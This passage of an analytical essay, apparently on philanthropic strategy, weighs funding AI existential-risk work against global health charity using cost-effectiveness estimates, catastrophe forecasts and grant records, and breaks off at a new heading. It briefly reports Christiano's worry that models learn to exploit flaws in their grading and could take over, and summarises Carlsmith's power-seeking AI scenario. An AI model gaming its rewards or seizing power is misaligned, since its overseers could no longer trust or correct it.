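A commenter on Lifland's post argued that the first $1 billion might be very cost-effective, but that the world would probably spend tens of billions over the next few decades, and later donations might be 10 to 100 times less cost-effective. A strict near-termist could then reasonably prefer malaria nets. Another commenter thought that counting only people alive today raises stranger questions than Lifland's table suggested. For example, human extinction would end factory farming, which might affect whether a near-termist who cares about animals should want to prevent extinction.

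In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked further ahead, valuing everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years equally and ignoring everyone after that. It modelled twelve hypothetical $100 million projects with different chances of having any effect and of doing harm. The weakest would lower existential risk by about 0.002 percentage points per $1 billion and save 13 healthy years per $1,000, which just meets the bar of $100 per healthy year. Malaria nets save 19 healthy years per $1,000. A project that lowered the risk by 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion would be about ten times as cost-effective as nets.

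Those results depend partly on counting people who are not born yet. They imply that extinction would destroy about 1.2 trillion healthy years of life, nearly four times as many as people alive today have left. If only people alive today are counted, the weakest project falls well below the bar, and the tenfold advantage over nets shrinks to less than threefold.

The model also shows how much the chance of doing harm matters. Two of the projects differ only in their chance of helping if they have any effect, which is 90% for one and 55% for the other. The safer project saves 188 healthy years per $1,000 and the riskier one 88. A donor who is even slightly averse to making things worse would rather do nothing than fund the riskier one.

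In 2021 Cotra gave 80,000 Hours a much less favourable figure of about $200 trillion per world saved. The figure was for a large programme to speed up developing vaccines and antivirals against new pathogens. If the programme made a mature rapid response available in 2040 instead of 2041, it would remove part of one year's pandemic risk. Cotra meant this as a cautious minimum for what long-termist money could achieve, and she thought AI work was more cost-effective. The programme would be very good value to a long-termist. But at the $100 bar a world is worth $32 trillion, so for a near-termist the programme costs about six times too much, unless it also prevents enough deaths in smaller pandemics.

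At the other extreme, the forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates that the median AI safety researcher lowers existential risk by 31 in a million over a career. At the global health bar, that career would be worth about $1 billion. The estimate is hard to believe for a typical researcher, since it implies that a thousand of them would together lower the risk by 3 percentage points.

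The next table converts the main estimates into the reduction in risk per $1 billion spent, and compares the benefit to people alive today with the benefit the $100 bar requires. For simplicity, it treats every catastrophe as immediate.

| Estimate | Fall in risk per $1 billion | Good done, relative to the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline applied to the United States | 0.000012 points | 1/250 |
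| Shulman and Thornley, minimum for all three risks | 0.00025 points | 1/20 |
| Cotra, minimum for biosecurity | 0.0005 points | 1/6 |
| Shulman and Thornley, best guess | 0.00125 points | 1/4 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI | 0.001 points | 1/3 |
| Rethink Priorities, project with a 55% chance of helping | 0.008 points | 2.6 times |
| Rethink Priorities, project with a 90% chance of helping | 0.016 points | 5 times |
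| Lifland, AI | 0.033 points | 11 times |

The highest figure is nearly 3,000 times the lowest. Only Jones, Greaves and MacAskill, and Lifland give figures for AI alone, and none of them used the results of actual grants to estimate the effect of the money.

### What shorter timelines change

The sooner a catastrophe comes, the more of its victims are alive today and the more years they have to lose. In the first table, preventing an immediate extinction is four times as valuable as preventing one in 40 years. Discounting widens the difference. Shulman and Thornley's most cautious calculation gives $646 billion of benefits after ten years, but the same benefits after 20 years would be worth only $328 billion, less than the measures cost.

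Having less time to act has the opposite effect. In Jones's model, ideal spending rises from 10.2% of GDP a year when the danger is 20 years away to 16.9% when it is five years away. Yet this spending removes only 44% of the removable risk over five years, compared with 76% over 20. The unit problem makes the exact percentages unreliable, but it is plausible that people with less time should spend faster and will still achieve less.

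Cotra expected the best opportunities for AI risk funding to come roughly five to ten years before transformative AI. Earlier, funders would know too little about what form the danger would take, and fewer people would want to work on it. Later, other funders might be giving so much that each grant would matter less. If transformative AI is only a few years away, part of that period has already passed.

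Coefficient Giving has responded by moving faster. It recently approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation about it. One of its AI teams plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others hedge across different timelines. Its head of AI grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if timelines are long.

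The near-termist case for funding AI safety depends more on how much grants reduce the risk than on when transformative AI arrives. Timelines change the value of success by a factor of about four, while estimates of what money can achieve differ by a factor of thousands. A donor who thinks $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.00025 points should reject AI on near-termist grounds even if the catastrophe would come next year, while one who accepts Lifland's figure should fund AI safety even if it is 40 years away. Short timelines therefore strengthen the near-termist case but are not enough to establish it. A higher probability of catastrophe would strengthen it more, if funders can trust the forecasts.

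Delaying AI is also a greater loss on a near-termist view than on a long-termist one. Jones found in earlier work that if AI reduces mortality, people might rationally accept quite large risks to get it. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of new cures for disease. Near-termists therefore have a stronger case for research that makes AI safer than for policies that slow it down.

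### Why timelines can speed up global health spending

Short timelines also give a funder a reason to spend global health money sooner. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving called rapid progress in AI a "secondary factor" in its decision, with Good Ventures, to spend faster. If the world handles transformative AI safely, it could become far richer and need less global health charity, so a funder with a fixed pot of money should spend more of it now.

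Cotra described similar reasoning in 2021. A colleague was building a model in which Open Philanthropy's near-termist money grows in the markets while the opportunities to spend it get worse, because other donors take some of them and the world gets better. The ideal rate of spending depends on which happens faster. Transformative AI could make the opportunities disappear much more quickly, though it might also make the investments grow faster.

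AI seems to have played a small part in the decision. Coefficient Giving's main reason was that it expected much more money for global health from Good Ventures and other donors. Berger and Reid have different AI timelines, and the organisation is still studying what transformative AI would mean for its health programmes. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), published that September, again cites the expected funding and the time charities need to grow, and does not mention AI timelines.

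The risk of a catastrophe also lowers the value of global health grants, since a child saved from malaria by a bed net could later die in the catastrophe. But the effect is modest unless the risk is very high. If the child would otherwise live another 60 years, a 10% chance of extinction in ten years' time reduces the expected benefit by five years, or about 8%. A 50% chance reduces it by about 42%.

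So short timelines can speed up both budgets at once. They do not show that money should move from one to the other.

### Whether AI should compete for near-termist money

Coefficient Giving wants its funding bar within global health to match GiveWell's, because if one bar were higher, moving money to that funder would do more good with the same total spending. The same reasoning applies to AI and global health whenever a funder measures both in healthy years of life, which suggests that AI grants should compete with malaria nets for funding if they clear the same bar.

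The best reply is that near-termists' doubts go beyond the value of future people. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy's near-termist staff did care about later generations, for example when they paid for efforts to eradicate malaria. They might instead doubt that anyone can affect existential risk, or dislike work that gives little feedback. Someone with those doubts has no reason to trust Lifland's $375 estimate merely because it counts only people alive today.

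This reply justifies a heavy discount for weak evidence, but it is a poor reason to exclude AI altogether. Coefficient Giving's health programme already includes policy and research grants that it considers riskier than GiveWell's, and it holds them to the same $100 bar. It could apply that bar to an AI grant too, although the evidence would be much weaker.

AI risk work would also have to compete with animal welfare for funding. Using its own estimates of how much hens can suffer, Rethink Priorities found that $1,000 spent on cage-free campaigns does as much good as 1,132 years of healthy human life. None of the nine AI-scale risk projects that it considered at all realistic did better than 844 years per $1,000, even when it counted people born over the next century or more. A near-termist who accepts these estimates would move money from the malaria programme to cage-free campaigns before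 moving it to AI risk.

A less drastic option is for both buckets to contribute to the same grant. If a $1 billion grant lowers the risk by 0.001 points, it is worth about $320 million at the global health bar, so the near-termist bucket could pay up to that much and the long-termist bucket the rest. But the near-termist money would achieve nothing extra if the long-termist bucket would have paid the full cost anyway. This objection is serious at present because the main limit on Coefficient Giving's AI work is staff time, and extra money from the health budget would do little to speed up the hiring of good grantmakers.

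Without separate worldview buckets, the whole budget would depend on a few uncertain numbers. Suppose a funder divides money only between AI work and malaria nets, counts only people alive today, and accepts Karnofsky's rough curve of diminishing returns. If AI work does 12 times as much good per dollar as nets, as in Lifland's table, it should get about 97% of the money. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, nets do about three times as much good per dollar as AI work, so AI work should get about 16%.

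A funder who trusted the higher figure could still keep a bucket for straightforward charity. Open Philanthropy never justified that bucket by its cost-effectiveness, so even a perfect estimate of lives saved per dollar would not settle whether to keep it.

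## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and whether they can justify the spending

Estimates of what AI grants achieve depend on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and some sceptics think nobody knows this well enough to justify spending large sums. Splitting the money between worldviews protects a funder who is wrong about how much animals or future generations matter. It offers less protection against a bad forecast, because a funder who overestimates the danger from AI will probably also set aside too much money for catastrophic risks.

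Overestimating the risk could be expensive. If the true chance that AI kills everyone were one in a million, removing that risk entirely would save 320,000 years of healthy life in expectation among people alive today. At Coefficient Giving's bar for health grants, that would be worth $32 million, about a thirtieth of what the organization expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

### What people have estimated

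In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, the organisers asked the guests, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 from any cause, not only AI. Fifty-nine guests agreed to have their answers published.

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed a much broader group of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

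A third set of estimates comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars. They spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, but few changed their minds. The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's latest figures on catastrophe, from May and June 2026.

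| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 summit guests, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | Mean 34.1%, middle half 14–50% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | Middle half 0.25–12% |
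| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half from about 0 to 1% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI killing over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% | |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI killing over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% | |

The highest median is 66 times the lowest, though the questions differ. Individual answers vary far more. Among the tournament's experts and superforecasters, the 5th percentile for extinction from AI was about one in a million and the 95th percentile was 37%, even after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

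Some of the spread comes from who takes part. Most of the summit's guests had already concluded that existential risk deserved their attention, and one reader of the results complained that the organisers had mainly invited people who shared an outlook. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% to nearly the same question that the AI researchers had answered. Low answers can have a similar problem. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main concepts in AI safety, so some may never have considered the arguments for a high estimate.

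*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models, asked the same question as AI researchers, gave a median answer of 10%. These forecasts do not help because, according to the paper, the models were probably reproducing their training data, including published polls of experts.

### How wording changes the answers

Grace and colleagues asked groups of researchers about extinction in different wordings, and between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared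 an existential threat. In a different survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risks when asked simply what worried them most about AI.

Wording has an even larger effect on timelines. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines could do every *occupation* by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The researchers also put the task milestone 34 years away when asked for the probability for a given year, but 17 years away when asked for the year for a given probability.

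Predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, vary in the same way. The summit's guests gave a median date of 2033. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert said 2050, but the panel had to predict when most of its members would agree that AGI existed, under a demanding definition. Questions of this kind are easy to misread. The institute's earlier report on the same panel, *Introducing LEAP*, contained an error in its account of a question about what other panellists would think, which the institute corrected after readers found it.

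"Catastrophe" is just as ambiguous. People in the industry often quote their "p(doom)", a best guess at the chance that AI ends in disaster, but according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction and others do not. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changes. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses with no deaths.

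A funder therefore has to use a forecast of the outcomes that each bucket counts, and most near-termist estimates count only deaths and lost years of health. One of the summit's guests put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that an AI takeover would, in expectation, kill about half the people alive. Even if the summit's 25% is right, using it unadjusted to calculate lives saved will probably overstate the near-termist case at least twofold.

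### How earlier forecasts of AI have fared

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Participants had underestimated progress on four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

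Researchers in the field also brought their forecasts forward between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys. Their date for an even chance of the task milestone moved from 2060 to 2047. In 2023 they gave an even chance that AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Experts still disagreed widely in a 2025 survey. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%.

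In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the panel also predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Berger, who had spent most of his time at Coefficient Giving on global health, had already changed his mind because of rapid AI progress. In March 2026 he wrote in the organization's annual letter that people with short timelines had predicted progress much more accurately than he had. He had at first doubted that AI risk work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he had half expected progress to slow, but it continued. He now regarded continued fast progress as the default, though he added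 that extrapolating recent trends can also drive bubbles.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

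The forecasting record is good evidence against low estimates of the risk that depend on slow AI progress. It is weaker evidence that high estimates are right, because a person can correctly predict that AI will win a mathematics medal and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. They underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

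### No reference class, theory or track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI catastrophe.

Forecasters can estimate the chance of an event from similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer, for example, predicts car accidents from the records of similar drivers. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI catastrophe, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

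Forecasters can sometimes rely on theory when there are no past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists can use thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on future inventions and how people govern them, and no theory predicts either.

That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster might defend with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that such a record may not reveal a habit of overstating small risks. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster got the better score, a judge would have to compare about 100 million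 predictions under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. One popular rule even encourages the mistake, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, whose members have long worried about AI. They think that if any estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do. The tournament's early results weaken that view, since the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI.

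Their conclusion is about governments, which need reasons the public can examine before restricting what people do. They say forecasts may still be useful to private decision-makers, and a foundation is one. They also leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. A foundation cannot place the burden of proof on one side, because it has to spend its money on something, and giving too little to AI risk could be as serious a mistake as giving too much.

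The most direct reply is that an unreliable estimate may be too low as easily as too high. One reader of the essay noted that Narayanan and Kapoor were confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and asked how they could know. The forum post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that nothing in principle prevents people from building superintelligence, so a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. But a sceptic can accept that chance of superintelligence and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

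Another reader raised a difficulty that matters more to a grantmaker, which is that a forecast of AI catastrophe already includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent one. If astronomers were sure to deflect every asteroid, the risk from asteroids would be close to zero, but their work would still be needed. There is no clear way to say what would happen without AI safety work, because companies make their products controllable partly to sell them. So a grantmaker with a perfect forecast of the risk still would not know how much of it a grant removes.

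Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, in the essay "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They now call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think that people and organisations, which change slowly, will determine how quickly AI affects society. They describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. A funder who accepted this view would have a reason to reallocate its AI budget, but not to abolish it.

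### The optimizer's curse

If a funder puts AI first because it came top of a list of threats, that choice is itself evidence that the estimate is too high. Someone who makes rough estimates for many options and picks the highest will tend to pick one that they overestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Experienced bidders at auctions allow for it by offering less than they think an item is worth, since winning suggests that everyone else valued it less. In June 2026 a blogger simulated the effect on a ranking of threats to humanity:

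1. The model creates 100 threats and gives each a true probability of destroying humanity. The lowest possible value is one in ten million, and high values are rare. Only a tenth of threats exceed one in a million, and only a hundredth exceed one in 100,000.
2. An imaginary researcher estimates each probability with a random error. About 68% of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth.
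3. The researcher picks the threat with the highest estimate, and the model compares the estimate with the true value.
4. The model repeats the process several thousand times.

The top-ranked threat typically appears to have about a 1% chance of destroying humanity, when the true figure is about one in a million. The median overestimate is a factor of 60,000, because the largest of 100 errors is usually a factor of about 80,000, while nine in ten of the true probabilities lie within a factor of ten of one another. The researcher's ranking therefore mostly reflects errors in the estimates.

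Changing the inputs changes the size of the overestimate but rarely removes it. With 10 threats, it falls to about 1,000, and with 1,000 threats it rises to about a million. If most estimates are within a factor of 10 of the truth instead of 100, the overestimate is about 100 times smaller. It disappears only when several inputs are favourable at once, for example when there are few threats, small errors, large real differences between threats and a general tendency to underestimate danger.

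The model also suggests that speculative threats are overrated relative to well-studied ones. Suppose that half the threats are well studied, with estimates typically off by a factor of 10, and the other half are speculative, with estimates typically off by a factor of 100. The top speculative threat then looks 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, but is actually a quarter as dangerous. For comparison, Toby Ord's published estimates put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war.

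One objection is that most people who estimate AI risk never rank 100 threats. The blogger answers that people ask about AI rather than supervolcanoes because somebody else ranked AI highly. The groups that keep putting AI near the top are not independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the ranking is more than noise. Many of them drew on the same early writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1999 thought the greatest threat was a war fought with nanotechnology and expected it by 2015.

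The model's weakest part is the distribution of true probabilities. The blogger chose its shape because the severity of wars, earthquakes and terrorist attacks follows a similar pattern, and admits this is a loose analogy. With the chosen numbers, there is only about a one-in-1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1%. Under the model, a 5% risk from AI is therefore almost impossible before anyone has looked at AI. Someone has good reason to reject that starting point if they think building machines more capable than people is unlike the other threats on the list.

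Funders should not use the factor of 60,000 to set budgets, but the correction is probably in the right direction. GiveWell cut its estimate for deworming programmes by a factor of about eight because the estimate relied heavily on a single trial. The blogger could not find a comparable correction in published estimates of existential risk, even though those estimates are not based on any trials.

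### Averaging over uncertain steps

Alex Bates, a health economist, reached a low figure by a different method in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. He started from a model by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, in which a catastrophe happens only if several things go wrong. For example, safe AI must be much harder to build than unsafe AI that looks attractive, and an AI system that seeks power must then gain enough power to disempower humanity. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He asked how likely each of six steps was, assuming that AGI existed and the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

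Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. Because the answers are multiplied, a low one is hard to offset. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1%, even if the remaining step is certain. Just over half of his simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. His headline figure was the geometric mean of the results, 1.6%.

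The geometric mean is the wrong average for a funder. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and a grant removes a hundredth of it in either case. The grant lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points in the first case and 0.49 in the second, or 0.25 on average. That is a hundredth of the simple average, 25%, whereas the geometric mean is 7%. Because Bates drew the six answers independently, the simple average of his simulated risks should stay close to 18.7%. Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the version he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagreed about which average to use. One defended geometric averaging as a good way to combine different people's forecasts, but another asked what bet it would support when the uncertainty is about which world we live in.

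Bates admits that his method works badly if the steps are correlated, and they probably are, since a person who thinks AI will be hard to make safe may also think it will be hard to contain. The shape of the distribution is his more useful result, because an 18.7% average could mean that the danger is probably small but might be enormous. Finding out which is true would then be very valuable, so he advises funders to spend much more on research into it, and thinks the chance of containing a hostile AI is a good place to start.

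Bates first wrote the essay for a competition run by another grantmaker, the Future Fund, which closed before it could award the prizes. Open Philanthropy revived the idea in March 2023 as its AI Worldviews Contest, to find arguments that might change its views on when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Staff from its global health and long-termist teams sat on the panel. If AGI arrived by 2070, panellists' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it ranged from 5% to 50%.

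Schukraft reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest drew 135 entries and that six winners shared $225,000. One first-place prize went to an argument that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, a second-place prize to an attempt to estimate the risk from reference classes, and a third-place prize to Bates. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the tournament, which it called the "best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

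Some readers took the list of winners to mean that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried. Schukraft told them that the winning entries had not changed the judges' views much. The winners were predictably more sceptical than the judges, because the contest had asked for the best challenges to the judges' views. He announced no budget changes. The internal review already under way led staff to plan for more spending on catastrophic risks. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) counts the prize money as spending on AI risk.

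### What unreliable forecasts mean for the size of the bucket

A funder could use these forecasts to justify an AI budget of almost any size. The next table shows how money would be divided between AI work and malaria nets, counting only people alive today. It uses Karnofsky's rough curve of diminishing returns and Lifland's estimate that AI work does 12 times as much good per dollar as nets if the risk is 10%. It assumes that a grant removes the same fraction of the risk regardless of its size, and that every catastrophe kills everyone.

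| Source of the probability | Risk | AI's ideal share |
|---|---|---|
| Median summit guest | 25% | 99% |
| Median AI researcher | 5% | 93% |
| Median AI expert in the tournament | 3% | 86% |
| Median superforecaster in the tournament | 0.38% | 25% |
| Typical true risk of the top threat in the optimizer's curse model | 0.0001% | Almost nothing |

A funder who is unsure which row is right should average the risks rather than the shares. If a donor gives a 90% probability to the one-in-a-million figure and 10% to the summit guests' 25%, the average risk is about 2.5% and AI's ideal share is 83%. Under this method, a sceptic would cut the AI budget to almost nothing only if they were extremely confident that the risk is tiny. But the answer depends almost entirely on the estimate of AI risk that the donor trusts least. Results like this led Karnofsky to prefer cluster thinking.

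Doubts about the forecasts do less to weaken the long-termist case for funding AI risk reduction over bed nets. If the risk were one in a million and $1 billion cut it by 1%, each expected life saved would cost $1,000 in the smallest future Greaves and MacAskill consider, which has 10¹⁴ lives. That is a quarter of the cost with nets. A low risk also makes a long future more plausible, as Thorstad's model implies. To reject the long-termist case, a sceptic also needs a reason to distrust either the estimate of what money can achieve or the use of expected value when the probabilities are so small.

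Doubts about the forecasts matter more when a funder divides money between AI and biosecurity. Both causes protect the same future, so the size of that future cannot make up for AI risk having been overstated by more than pandemic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow. Given those shares and the firmer evidence behind pandemic estimates, a funder should be reluctant to give AI nearly all of a shared budget.

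None of these forecasts is precise enough to show that 40% of a foundation's money is a better share for AI than 20%. They do give a funder good reason to avoid both extremes and to stay flexible enough to change the share as evidence arrives. Some of that evidence will come in 2030, when the next group of the tournament's questions resolves, though Christiano fears that a takeover could come first.

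A funder can also choose grants whose value does not depend on a particular forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible, and one of their readers added that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Berger similarly says that Coefficient Giving spreads its bets on AI and supports work that seems good across many possible futures. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, would be useful whether or not AI threatens humanity's survival. As more of the AI budget goes to such grants, the right size for that budget depends less on estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

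## What the grant records show about the split

Forecasts can justify almost any AI budget, so they cannot explain why Coefficient Giving chose the one it has. Its grant records show how it has divided its money. Its 2018 targets were at least 50% for long-termist causes and about 10% for straightforward charity. If those targets reflected a settled judgement about worldviews, later spending should resemble them.

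### The targets and the totals

In 2023, Open Philanthropy reported that about 70% of its funding through 2022 had gone to global health and wellbeing, a portfolio that includes farm animal welfare, and about 30% to long-termist areas. The table combines that review with later reviews and announcements. Dashes mark years without comparable figures.

| Year | Total | AI safety | Biosecurity | AI and biosecurity, share | GiveWell's recommendations | GiveWell, share |
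|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $400–450M | – | – | – | $300M | 67–75% |
| 2022 | Over $650M | – | – | – | $350M | About 54% |
| 2023 | Over $750M | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | About $650M | $168M | $30M | About 30% | $87M | About 13% |
| 2025 | Over $1B | $351M | $65M | About 42% | About $100M (planned) | About 10% |
| 2026 | About $2.6B | Over $1B (on track) | Over $150M so far | About 44% | $1B (committed) | About 38% |

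The AI column covers what Coefficient Giving calls technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (mainly recruiting and training people). It leaves out some other work on catastrophic risks, such as forecasting, so the true long-termist shares are probably a little higher. In August 2026 the organisation committed $352 million to this AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Two of the totals are estimates. The 2024 total is about $650 million because Coefficient Giving gave over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. The 2026 total assumes that spending outside AI, biosecurity and GiveWell stays at its 2025 level of about $480 million. Those other programmes are growing too, which would lower the shares in the last row, but further AI and biosecurity grants before the end of the year would raise the shares for those two areas.

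On these figures, long-termist causes received less than half of the money in every year with a usable breakdown. GiveWell's share was far above 10% in 2021, 2022 and 2026, and close to 10% in 2024 and 2025. In 2018, Open Philanthropy thought that giving more than 50% to straightforward charity would clearly be too much if other opportunities seemed likely to do far more good. GiveWell's recommendations received more than 50% in both 2021 and 2022.

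However, the 2018 targets applied to all the capital the donors would eventually give away, not to each year's grants. Open Philanthropy thought its giving might not peak for ten years or more, and each bucket could save money for later years. It could therefore spend 30% on long-termist causes at first and still reach 50% in the end. Grant records cannot rule this out, because they don't include the donors' plans for unspent money.

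The target will still be hard to reach while health spending grows this fast. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving described its $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations as a one-off surge. Reid has since announced another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, or $1.75 billion a year. To receive half of the total in those years, long-termist causes would need $1.75 billion a year plus as much as farm animals, science and every other programme receive combined.

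### Why outside counts disagree

Outside analysts usually work from public grant databases, and how they categorize grants can change the split they report. In *Historical EA funding data* (2022), Tyler Maule combined the records of several funders linked to effective altruism. He counted $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. His summary left out the roughly 20% of Open Philanthropy's money that had gone to other areas, such as criminal justice reform. Leaving out a fifth of the money would raise a 30% long-termist share to 37.5%.

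Open Philanthropy's downloadable grant file can also understate its AI funding, because some grants had two labels, one for AI and a broader one for long-termism, and the file kept only one. A reader of Maule's post concluded from the file that Open Philanthropy had given only $1.8 million to AI work in the first eight months of 2022, about a tenth of what FTX's Future Fund had given. Maule pointed out that an AI grant from March, worth over $13 million, appeared in the file only as long-termism.

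Grants also reach the database late. In the comments on *Open Philanthopy’s allocation by cause area*, a reader asked why the database contained only about $350 million for 2021 when the foundation said it had given roughly $450 million. The reply was that staff were still publishing that year's grants, especially those from its last months. Another commenter attributed the sharp swings in the AI totals to a few giant grants to new organisations, above all CSET, a think tank on technology and security. A single year's AI share from that period is therefore weak evidence of a change in policy.

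Missing grants can reverse a conclusion. In November 2025, Jacco Rubens updated Maule's count in *Historical EA funding data* (2025) and initially concluded that funding had been falling since 2022 and that AI was drawing money away from global health. Commenters told him that the database might lack up to half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants for catastrophic risks, and that GiveWell expected to grant $155 million more than he had estimated. Rubens added the new figures and withdrew some of his observations. One reader also found that, in his data, global health funding fell by 9% and long-termist funding by 13% between 2022 and 2024, which does not fit a transfer from health to AI.

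A newer site, which Foerster (2026) describes in *EA Grants Database*, had the same problem. A reader found no Coefficient Giving grants there dated after September 2025, although one of the organisation's own pages listed several. Foerster fixed the problem the same day.

Even a complete copy of the public database would not cover all the funding. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the database generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures, and those donors supplied about 15% of the 2024 total. They often choose a cause before they approach Coefficient Giving, so their gifts affect the overall shares without showing how Coefficient Giving would divide unrestricted money. The annual reviews also have gaps. A reader of the 2023 review complained that Berger had again not said how the health and wellbeing portfolio was split between people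 and animals.

### What a bar of 1,000x means

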